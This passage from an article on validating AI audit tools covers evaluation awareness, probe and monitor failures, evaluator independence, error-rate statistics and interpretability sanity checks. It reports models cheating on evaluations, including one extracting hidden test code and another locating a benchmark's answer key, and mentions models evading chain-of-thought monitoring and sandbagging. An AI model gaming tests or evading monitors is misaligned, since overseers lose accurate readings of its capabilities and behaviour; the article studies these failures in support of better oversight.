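# Validating AI audit tools independently of the system under test

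## How a system can affect the tools that inspect it

An audit tool is any procedure or program that produces evidence about what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what happens inside it while it works. Examples include an exam with an answer key and a program that scans a model's internal numbers for signs of deception. Developers use the results, or readings, when they decide whether a model is safe to release. Validating a tool means finding out how far people can trust its readings. Engineers routinely validate scales and pressure gauges, but validating AI audit tools is more complicated because the system under test (the model together with the software around it) can change the reading, and sometimes the tool as well.

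A case from June 2026 gives an idea of the size of the effect. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR (2026) estimated the model's "50% time horizon" at about 11.3 hours, 71 hours, or more than 270 hours, depending entirely on how it scored the runs in which the model had cheated.

A time horizon expresses a model's ability as a length of human work, an idea that *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each one. The model then attempts every task in six separate runs, and METR fits a curve to the results:

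p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a person takes to do a task, p(t) is the model's chance of success on it, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. It measures task difficulty, not how long the model runs. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved roughly a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

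The formula also shows why the scoring rule can change the result so much. For a strong model, the longest tasks determine where the curve crosses one half, and time enters as a logarithm, so changing a handful of long tasks from failures to successes multiplies the horizon. METR's usual rule counts cheating as failure, which gave the 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Counting the same runs as successes gave the figure above 270. Excluding them left several of the long tasks with no data and gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 for the same person in boots. METR considers none of the three estimates robust, and it regards anything above 16 hours as unreliable on METR (2026)'s suite of 228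 tasks.

METR has since published newer measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Longer tasks extend the instrument's range, but they don't settle how to treat a run in which the model got hold of the answers.

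### How the tools produce a reading

A time horizon comes from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The result is the share of tasks the model passes or, as with a time horizon, a figure computed from those passes. Many answers are too open-ended for an automatic rule, so evaluators often give them to a grader model, a language model that scores each answer against a set of criteria. An auditing agent is a language model that plans an investigation, carries it out and writes up what it found, using tools such as a chat window to the model under inspection. All of these can work as black-box tools, using only the inputs and outputs of the model under inspection.

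White-box tools use the model's weights or its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. The simplest is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations from labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, and that then scores any new input. The logit lens takes activations from a middle layer and puts them through the model's final step, which turns activations into predictions of the next word. Its reading is a list of the words the model would rank highest if it stopped computing there. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a large set of components, using only a few at a time. Its reading is the list of active components, each of which researchers label by looking at the texts that activate it. An activation verbalizer is a language model trained to describe another model's activations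 in words, so its reading is a sentence or a paragraph.

### Four routes from the system to the reading

The most familiar way a system can affect an audit tool is by acting differently when its situation looks like a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects published cases. In one, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that a model's covert behaviour increased when they suppressed its reasoning about whether it was being tested, and decreased when they introduced such reasoning. Because this was an experiment, it is decent evidence that recognising a test causes some of the good behaviour. The score on such a test therefore depends partly on how much the test looks like one.

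Training can also affect audit tools, especially white-box ones. If a developer keeps training a model after a researcher has fitted a deception probe to it, the model's activations shift, and the unchanged probe may start tracking something else. The problem gets worse if the developer trains against the probe's score. Rewarding the model for a low score can remove the deception or move it to where the probe no longer detects it, and the score falls in both cases.

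The same worry applies to a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the chain of thought, because such training would pressure the model to conceal its intentions. METR also found some reassurance in GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour, reasoning that OpenAI had caught and reported it and would probably catch worse. METR says it could become more worried if a future model showed far fewer bad tendencies, since the model might only have become better at avoiding detection. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* therefore includes the question of whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment.

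GPT-6.2 Astra, a later OpenAI model, is a more concrete example. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that Gray Swan, a startup that tests models, found that it gamed the scoring in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios, the lowest rate in a comparison where the highest was 62.8%. But OpenAI's safety report, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra, and more success at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. The model may still cheat less than the others, but its low rate is weaker evidence of that than the same rate would be from a model without these traits.

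A tool built from the system can also inherit its faults. The logit lens decodes activations with the model's own last step. An activation verbalizer may start out as a copy of the model whose activations it describes, and a grader may come from the same family as the model whose answers it marks. Suppose a model has learned, falsely, that a certain medicine is safe in pregnancy, and the grader learned from much the same text. The grader will mark the wrong answer as right, and running it again won't correct the error. METR's check for cheating is somewhat exposed to this problem. Language models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs, and human reviewers look at the flagged ones. A cheating run that nothing flags is recorded as a success.

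Finally, the model may be able to reach the tool's code or its test material. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in METR's tests. In one task it packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe a related incident with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research. The model worked out from the odd specificity of a question that it was probably facing a benchmark, guessed which one, found the answer key and used it. A model that does programming work for its developer may also write some of the code that later tests it. (Designing the test is apparently harder. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of the evaluations that models designed for them to be useful.)

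None of these routes requires the model to intend anything. A probe goes stale because the model's internal numbers have changed, and two models share a false belief because they learned from the same documents. A model can also behave differently in tests and in ordinary use without scheming. Vishwarupe and colleagues claim that the test setting has become one of the inputs to which the model responds, and they explicitly make no claim about awareness in a philosophically loaded sense. They cite work by the UK AI Security Institute on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in which the measured level differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the user phrased the input as a question. That difference can be explained without supposing that the model thought it was in a test. METR likewise believes that the prompts and the exact wording of its tasks affect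 how often models cheat. Intent would still matter, because a model that wanted to mislead its examiners could be expected to look for a way round each repair.

### Three senses of independence

The obvious response is to ask for tools that are independent of the system. People mean at least three things by this.

An audit tool's errors should be unrelated to the system's errors, meaning that the tool is no more likely to be wrong on cases the system gets wrong than on other cases. Overall accuracy can hide a failure to meet this condition. Imagine a model that gets 10 answers out of 100 wrong, and a grader that misjudges five of the 100. If the grader's mistakes fall at random, it will pass an average of 0.5 of the 10 wrong answers. If all five mistakes fall on the wrong answers because the grader shares the model's misconceptions, it will pass five of the 10, even though its overall accuracy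 is 95% in both cases.

Independence can also mean that the system cannot alter the tool or the validation data, which are the cases with known answers that people use to check the tool. This is a security question about who or what has access to which files.

The third is that the validator does not answer to the developer, whether for money, for access or for permission to publish.

Independence from the developer, errors unrelated to the model's, and a secure test can each exist without the others. A university group that pays for its own audit and publishes without asking anyone is independent of the developer. But if its grader is closely related to the model under test, their errors are related too, and if its questions and answers are on a public website that the model can search, the test is not secure. A team inside the developer might have human experts write the answer key and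 keep it on a machine the model cannot reach. That team may produce the better measurement, but outsiders have to trust the company's account of it.

In practice, evaluators tend to be only partly independent of the developer whose system they test. METR is a separate organisation and used its own tasks on GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model gained access to hidden test material, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post that reported this. METR says that the review concerned confidential information and that METR changed no conclusions as a result. It also says that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that readers should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Although its own measurement was in doubt, METR judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, partly because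 of other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

METR had deeper access for a later study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, but ran into a similar limit. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that companies still decide whether to grant such access, and that critics doubt whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Gray Swan says that it funds its public assessments itself and keeps editorial control. That would address the concern about the developer's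 influence, but not whether the models recognise Gray Swan's scenarios.

### Why a thermometer is easier to check

Validators can use two concepts from measurement theory, reliability and construct validity. Reliability is how closely repeated or equivalent measurements agree. Construct validity is how well a measurement reflects the property it is meant to measure. Running a test more times helps with reliability but does little for construct validity. If Claude Opus 4.6 found the BrowseComp answer key every time, its score would be stable but would still be a poor guide to how well it researches questions that have no answer key.

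Repeated readings in melting ice show whether a thermometer is consistent and whether it is accurate, because ice melts at zero Celsius whether or not anyone is measuring it. The thermometer can also be compared with one that works on a different physical principle. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) use temperature as a contrast case in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review of 210 safety benchmarks. They count only 79 that ground their definitions or measures in an established framework, external regulation or societal standard, a figure they offer as indicative. The "true value" that a benchmark's scores approximate is typically the output of an automated labeller or a language model acting as judge. A fall in a toxicity score from 0.48 to 0.23 therefore need not mean that users meet half as much harm, because nobody has tied the scale to anything outside it.

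Abilities have a similar problem of scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no unit like the degree Celsius, which represents the same difference anywhere on the scale. Time horizons partly provide an outside reference, since most task lengths come from timing people. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the task lengths remained reliable, but there were problems with the record of which tasks the model had really solved.

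If a tool reports that a model cannot do something and somebody then gets the model to do it under fair conditions, the tool was wrong. A test for hidden aims is seldom corrected this way, because a model that kept its aim hidden would be recorded as a correct negative. To check such a test, a validator needs models whose aims are known from some other source, and every available source is doubtful. The model's own account is part of what is in question. Good behaviour is consistent with both an honest model and one that behaves well only when watched. Interpreting activations requires a tool that also needs validating. Researchers can plant an aim in a model so that they know the right answer, but a planted aim may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

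## Setting the error rates a tool must meet

The claim "this tool detects deception" can't be tested, because no result would clearly contradict it. A testable version names the property, the models and conditions the claim covers, the decision that depends on the tool's reading, and the error rates acceptable for that decision. Sensitivity and specificity describe these errors. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the property that the tool flags, and the miss rate is 100% minus sensitivity. Specificity is the share of cases without the property that the tool leaves unflagged, and the false-alarm rate is 100% minus specificity.

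### Writing down the claim

A detector could work on one kind of deception and fail on another, because "deception" covers behaviours that may have little in common inside a model. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) distinguish conditioned deception, a learned response to a cue, from complex deception, where a system acts to influence somebody's beliefs. A model that has learned from extra training to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice is probably showing conditioned deception, while one that underperforms on a test because it reasons that a low score will get it released is showing complex deception.

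Role-play also makes the labels doubtful. One prompt in the honesty benchmark MASK casts the model as a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied to the President, but it also described its ramrod-straight posture and steady voice, which suggests that it was writing fiction. If the validator labels that answer as deception, a detector that doesn't flag it will be recorded as missing a deception when there may have been none.

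The choice of property also affects how people should build the tool. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 deception probes on one model, using pairs of prompts that told it to be honest or dishonest. The choice of prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a tool gives a random deceptive case a higher score than a random honest one, so guessing gets 0.5. On one part of MASK, the standard pair got 0.374 and a pair about lying under pressure got 0.697. They advise deciding which kind of deception matters and then matching the probe to it. But they mostly picked the matching probe after seeing the results, so the gains they report are closer to an upper limit than to what a user should expect.

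The claim also has to name the population of models it covers. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested four lie detectors at the UK AI Security Institute. The three that used activations or the probabilities of the model's answers had a median balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.81 to 0.85 on models that lied because a prompt told them to. On models that had learned to lie through training, the figure fell to between 0.50 and 0.65; guessing gives 0.50.

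A tool's error rates also depend on its threshold, the score above which a reading counts as a flag. Cooney and colleagues repeated an earlier probe experiment that had reported a sensitivity of at least 96% with 1% false alarms. After they corrected a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, the sensitivity was 73.2%. Newer results are more encouraging. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that on one large agent, at a 1% false-alarm rate, its best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the onset of misbehaviour than a language-model monitor did. Such claims need to specify the unit of the false-alarm rate, because a rate of 1% per step would give an honest run of 100 steps a 63% chance of at least one false flag if the steps were independent.

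The accuracy a tool needs depends on how people will use its results. Cooney and colleagues describe a "weak hope", in which a lie detector is one of many auditing tools and moderate accuracy is enough, and a "strong hope", in which the detector supports statements such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with at least 95% probability". They think the weak hope is plausible but the strong hope is well beyond current methods.

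A complete claim, specific enough for a test to refute, might read: "On models that have learned through training to conceal a goal, and with the threshold fixed beforehand, the probe flags at least 80% of the answers in which the model denies the goal and at most 1% of honest answers to similar questions. A flag leads to a week of further investigation."

### What a flag is worth when the property is rare

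Suppose an organisation audits 1,000 models, of which 1% have a hidden goal, with a tool that has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. The tool flags 8 of the 10 models with a hidden goal. It also flags 99 of the 990 without one. Only 8 of the 107 flags are right, or 7.5%. This share is the positive predictive value (PPV), and for a prevalence π it is

PPV = π × sensitivity / (π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity))

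Before the audit, the odds that a model has a hidden goal are 1 to 99. A flag multiplies those odds by the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate, 0.80/0.10 = 8, making them 8 to 99. Perfect sensitivity would raise the PPV only to 9.2%. For half the flags to be right at 80% sensitivity, the tool would need a specificity of about 99.2%.

The tool leaves 893 models unflagged and 2 of them have a hidden goal, so its negative predictive value, the share of unflagged cases that really lack the property, is 99.8%. This is less impressive than it looks, because 99% of the models had no hidden goal to begin with. They met the 95% standard of the strong hope before anyone audited them. If a fifth of the models had hidden goals, an unflagged model would be free of one with a probability of 94.7%, just short of the standard. So the strong hope depends on the prevalence of hidden goals as well as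 on the tool, and nobody knows that prevalence for the most capable models. A validator can calculate predictive values for a range of assumed prevalences instead. (The share of flagged models is no substitute, since the tool in the example flags 10.7% of models when 1% have the property, and any estimate from it needs a correction for the tool's errors.)

A detector can have a high AUC and still produce mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports results for tools that detect AI agents under an attacker's control. One had an AUC of 0.879. With attacks in 2% of runs and a threshold meant to catch 80% of them, it produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one. A second detector had an AUC of 0.936, and 23.8% of its alerts were correct, but it caught only 68% of attacks, so its threshold hadn't carried over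 to the test data.

*HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark of citation-checking tools, gives GPT-5.1 a positive predictive value (PPV) of 4.0% when 2% of entries are bad. It also points out that the ratio of detection rate to false-alarm rate, which determines how tools rank by PPV, does not depend on prevalence. A benchmark in which half the cases are positive can therefore show which tool is better, but not whether that tool is good enough to use.

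*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) recommends setting the threshold using only harmless cases. This is practical because a company has plenty of ordinary traffic and can choose the false-alarm rate on that traffic in advance, however common misuse is. But if 3% of harmless cases get the highest possible score, no threshold that flags anything can bring the false-alarm rate below 3%.

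Prevalence also matters when the audit tool is a safety benchmark. Yu and colleagues find that 79% of their 210 benchmarks rely mainly or only on pass/fail proportions, typically without confidence intervals. They suggest multiplying the rate at which a model fails to refuse by how often such requests occur in real use. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 84.8% of requests for sexual content. By their formula, this comes to about 1 and 900 unrefused requests per 100,000. (They print a figure equal to 120 for the second, which does not follow from the inputs they list.)

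With 8 true flags and 99 false ones, only 7.5% of flags are right, but acting on every flag is still worthwhile if overlooking a hidden goal does more than about 12 times as much harm as acting on a false alarm. That condition is easy to meet when acting means a few days of extra tests, and harder when it means cancelling a release. The organisation could also run a second tool on the 107 flagged models. If that tool had the same error rates and its errors were unrelated to the first tool's, about 6 true flags and 10 false ones would remain. Then 39% of flags would be right, but the combined sensitivity would be only 64%. If the second tool made the same mistakes as the first, it would repeat all 99 false flags.

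### When a tool misses nothing

Validators estimate these rates from a limited number of cases, and a perfect result on a small set proves less than people may expect. Suppose a tool catches all of n cases that are known to have the property. If its true miss rate is m and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − m)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for m gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

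m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 14 independent cases the bound is about 19%, and for 56 it is about 5%. Getting it below 1% takes 299 cases without a miss. A single miss among 56 cases raises the bound to about 8%. The same formula works for false alarms. Showing that a tool has the 99.2% specificity from the example above would require testing it on about 370 cases that lack the property, with no false flags.

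The more familiar formula for a standard error, √(s(1 − s)/n), does not work here because it gives zero when the success rate s is 100%, as if the result were certain. It also relies on the central limit theorem, which holds for large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against intervals based on this theorem for fewer than a few hundred data points.

The numbers 14 and 56 come from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which planted each of 14 hidden behaviours in four models to make 56 test models. The four models with the same behaviour share a base model and differ only in how the researchers trained them. If a tool finds the behaviour in one, it will probably find it in the others, so the other three add less information than three new behaviours would. The published results show this clustering. With only a chat window, the AuditBench auditing agent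 identified the animal welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 runs and deferring to users in 17 of 64.

The statistician Leslie Kish's design effect measures this loss. *GYROval* (2026) gives the effect as 1 + ρ(c − 1), where c is the number of cases per group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the effective number of independent cases. For 56 models in groups of four, that number is 56 if ρ is 0, about 22 if ρ is 0.5, and 14 if ρ is 1. A ρ of 0.5 gives a zero-miss bound of roughly 12.5%. But if a tool misses nothing, its results don't vary, so nobody can estimate ρ from them. Unless there is evidence about ρ from elsewhere, 14 is the safe number to use.

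Repeated runs on the same model also shouldn't be counted as independent cases, so 16 runs on each of 56 models don't provide 896 cases. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) examined a similar problem with DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error was about three times larger once he allowed for questions that shared a passage.

Only cases that have the property should count towards n. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked this for 13 AuditBench models before using them. The researchers required in advance that each model show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. Seven of the 13 passed, and the method under test worked on all seven. Even if the seven are independent, this result only bounds the miss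 rate at about 35%.

### Separating the model from the tool

People who use a tool to compare models need to know how much of the difference in readings comes from the models. A crossed design can measure this. The validator takes several versions of the tool, with different prompts or graders for example, and applies every version to every model, preferably several times. An analysis of variance then splits the variation in the readings into variance components, one of which is due to the models.

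The model component measures how far the models differ on average across versions. The version component arises when one version gives all the models higher scores, which doesn't affect their ranking. The model-by-version component is more troublesome because it means that different versions rank the models differently. The rest is variation between repeated runs. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses three runs per combination of model and version, because a single run can't separate this variation from the model-by-version component.

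The generalisability coefficient combines the components. For k versions and r runs of each, it is

G = σ²(model) / (σ²(model) + σ²(model × version)/k + σ²(run)/(kr))

It estimates how much of the variation between models would persist with new versions and runs. A common standard for decisions about individual cases is 0.80. Adding runs shrinks only the last term, so if the versions give conflicting results about the models, more runs of one version will not help much.

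In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) applied this method to probes for evaluation awareness. Researchers build such a probe by comparing a model's activations on prompts that say the model is being tested with its activations on prompts that look like ordinary use. Noël wrote six prompts of each kind, giving 36 pairs, and placed them around identical tasks for four models from one family. Differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the score, and the coefficient for a single pair was 0.018. Unlimited test questions would raise the coefficient only to 0.021, whereas unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. Changing only the ordinary-use prompt moved the correlation between model size and score from +0.94 to −0.82. Two published studies had reported opposite signs for that correlation, and the wording alone could have produced both results.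 Four models are very few, but the coefficient was also far below 0.80 in two other families.

*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, August 2026) applied the same analysis to what models say they prefer. Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown or less human oversight, using five instruments (prompt formats). One, for example, asked the model to choose between two outcomes, and another asked at what rate it would trade one for another. Each combination ran five times, for 11,400 scored responses. The analysis excluded three models that gave too many unusable answers, leaving five.

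The coefficients for single outcomes ranged from 0.000 to 0.894. The table gives five of the 15, with their variance components. Its last column gives the formula's result for one instrument and one run.

| Outcome | Model | Model × instrument | Run | G, 5 instruments, 5 runs | G, 1 instrument, 1 run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.223 | 0.894 | 0.36 |
| Properties of a successor | 0.155 | 0.195 | 0.346 | 0.746 | 0.22 |
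| Shutdown | 0.013 | 0.090 | 0.295 | 0.305 | 0.03 |
| Parallel instances | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.238 | 0.255 | 0.02 |
| Weight deletion | 0.000 | 0.683 | 0.490 | 0.000 | 0.00 |

Human oversight was the only outcome above 0.80, and even for that outcome, one answer to one instrument would be a poor guide. Hung also calculated a coefficient for each model's whole profile of 15 preferences. It was 0.348, and reaching 0.80 would take about 38 instruments. Of the variation specific to particular models, 87.6% changed with the instrument. The method itself could produce some of this, so he ran the same calculation on 200 artificial datasets with no instrument effect. The share stayed below 36.5% in 95% of them.

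This is good evidence that the instrument matters a great deal, but I wouldn't lean on any single coefficient.

Hung's estimates come from only five models, and the highest of 15 noisy estimates is likely to be too high. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which also analysed five models, got a coefficient of 0.251 for safety scores, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. Two of Hung's instruments agreed almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99), so he effectively had closer to four instruments than five. The missing answers were not random either, since Claude, one of the three excluded models, refused 18.4% of the requests. Hung worked alone in a research sprint, used one gateway and one language, and did not vary the described deployment context.

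A low coefficient can also have more than one cause. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns that every reliability ratio depends on the spread among the things measured, and recommends reporting the variance components beside it. In Hung's results, the instruments disagreed strongly about how the models compared on weight deletion. They disagreed less on running as parallel instances than on human oversight (0.029 against 0.047), but the coefficient for parallel instances was much lower because the models barely differed. A coefficient of zero therefore means that these instruments could not tell the five models apart, and doesn't show that models are indifferent to an outcome.

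### Errors that repeat

A high coefficient shows that readings agree with each other, but they can all be wrong. In Noël's study, two probes built with the same wording from different halves of the tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction. Probes built with different wordings had a similarity of only 0.37. A repeatability check that used a single wording would have shown nearly perfect agreement. A simple classifier that counted words could also separate the "testing" examples from the "deployment" examples used to score such probes, with an AUC of 0.993. A probe could therefore do well on these examples consistently by responding to the format of the text.

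The system under test can also cause a repeating error. Suppose that two of five models recognise every version of a test for harmful behaviour and behave well each time. Their low scores will recur across prompts, graders and runs. If each reading is the true level of the property plus a shift b that is constant for a given model, the model component in the formula is the variance of that sum. The analysis therefore treats differences in b as real differences between models, and the coefficient rises when b widens the gaps between them.

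Developers may have trained some models more thoroughly than others to express support for human oversight. Those models could then give the approved answer in all five formats, and the coefficient for Hung's most reliable outcome would be high whether or not the answers reflected anything the models would act on. More instruments of the same kind would not resolve this, because the trained answer would appear in those too. Cases with a known answer would help, and the simplest to construct are those in which the measured property is absent.

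## Checking that a tool reports nothing when there is nothing to find

In a negative control, a validator runs the tool on a case that lacks the property the tool is meant to detect, so any finding is a false positive. For a tool that reads a model's internal states, the usual case is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If the tool produces equally convincing explanations for this network and a trained one, its explanations are not evidence of what the trained network learned.

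*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts a negative control from neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotional content of the pictures. The analysis had tested each small volume of the brain separately without correcting for the number of tests. With 10,000 tests and a 5% threshold, about 500 would come out positive even if there were no real effect. The same mistake is easy to make with a neural network, which has many layers and many directions in each layer to test.

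Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues applied negative controls to image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to the classifier's decision. For a simple classifier f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, a map based on gradients is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the map. An edge detector traces the outlines in a picture without using the classifier, so its map can look sensible but stays the same whatever the classifier has learned.

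One test of saliency maps, which are meant to show which parts of a picture influenced a classifier's output, replaces the classifier's weights with random ones, either all at once or layer by layer, and compares the maps before and after. Another trains a classifier on shuffled labels, so that it can't learn what the pictures show. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), two methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced maps that did not depend on the weights or the training data. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) gives an example from a network trained on shuffled labels, where the map for a handwritten 3 still showed a 3. The method used to make that map multiplies each gradient by the value of the pixel, so the shape of the digit carries over into the map.

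Passing these tests is weaker evidence than failing them. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that results depend on how researchers randomise the weights, and suggested that random weights may simply make the gradients noisier. A map could then change a lot even if it was never a good explanation, and a program that drew random dots would also pass.

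### What each control rules out

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several alternatives to random weights, and the table adds the control that matters most for hidden behaviours. Embeddings are the vectors that represent each word or word fragment when it enters the model.

| Control | What it preserves | What a clear difference from the real case rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | Architecture and input text | Architecture and text are enough to produce the reading |
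| Random weights, trained embeddings | Also the learned embeddings | The embeddings are enough |
| One block of layers re-randomised | The rest of the network | The reading doesn't depend on that block |
| Partly trained model | What the model had learned by then | Early training is enough |
| Shuffled labels | The inputs | The tool does as well with meaningless labels |
| Randomly rotated activations | Distances and angles between activations | Distances and angles are enough |
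| Similar model without the planted behaviour | Nearly everything else | The tool finds the behaviour in any similar model |

Some controls are useless for some tools. A linear probe retrained on rotated activations will do as well as before, because training can rotate its weights to match. "Shuffled labels" can also refer either to the labels the classifier learns from, as in the work of Adebayo and colleagues, or to the labels the probe learns from, which is what someone checking a probe would normally shuffle.

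### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model
- a model with random weights throughout, drawn to match the mean and variance of the trained weights
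- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place
- the model as it was before any training
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of the embedding every time a word appeared

Heap and colleagues sampled 100 of the components each SAE uses to rebuild the activations. Another language model described each component from the texts that activated it, then used the description to judge which words in further examples activated it. In the largest Pythia model, the AUC curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise version was close to chance. The SAEs also rebuilt the activations about equally well for trained and random models. The gap between trained and random models was larger in the small models, and Heap and colleagues mention a 2023 study in which description scores distinguished trained from random single-layer models.

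The random models did well partly because many of their components responded to a single word, which made their activity easy to predict. In the untrained version of the largest model, one component was active on "trainers" whether the text was about tennis coaches, medical simulators or Asics shoes. Heap and colleagues therefore also used entropy to measure how widely each component's activity was spread over different words. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but tended to stay low in the random ones. The trained model also had components that responded to many different words and still fitted their descriptions.

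The usual scores failed the control, but the SAEs of trained and random models differed. Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models. They tested one family of models and repeated the measurements with five random seeds only for the smallest model.

### Randomising part of the tool

A validator can also randomise part of the tool instead of the inspected model. An SAE's encoder determines which components are active, and its decoder gives each component a direction and adds up the active directions to rebuild the activations. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made three restricted versions. One had a decoder frozen at random values, another had an encoder frozen at random values, and the third had to keep each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

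They compared these with fully trained SAEs on several measures. Explained variance is the quality of the reconstruction. Sparse probing tests how well the single most relevant component identifies a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, with 0.50 for guessing. Causal editing tests whether changing components can make the model say that Paris is in Japan while it still says that people there speak French. These are the results for one SAE design on a middle layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B:

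| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

On automatic description scores, the version with a nearly random decoder got 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90.

I think Korznikov and colleagues go too far in concluding that the baselines "match" trained SAEs. Their headline figures take the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline performs comparably to the trained SAEs on all of them. Across two models and three layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. The remaining comparisons don't show equality, because there were only three seeds per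 version. The nearly random decoder also has more freedom than its name suggests, because a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a learned direction at right angles to that starting point (0.8² + 0.6² = 1).

There is good evidence for the narrower conclusion that a good score on these measures doesn't establish that an SAE has found meaningful components. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen SAE explained none of the variance and was at chance on sparse probing, but it scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. The editing score averages success at changing one fact and success at leaving others alone, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. Without a baseline, a reader might take 0.527 for a moderately good result.

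Korznikov and colleagues also ran the opposite check, using artificial data with 3,200 known directions to find. In their more realistic setting, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct data well while getting most of its components wrong, even when there are real ones to find.

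### Treating an explanation as an estimate

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that researchers should treat an explanation of a network like any other statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty and a test against specific alternatives. For the random-weights control, the test works as follows. The researcher runs the whole method on the real network and records a score, such as a probe's accuracy. They then run the same method on B random networks and calculate

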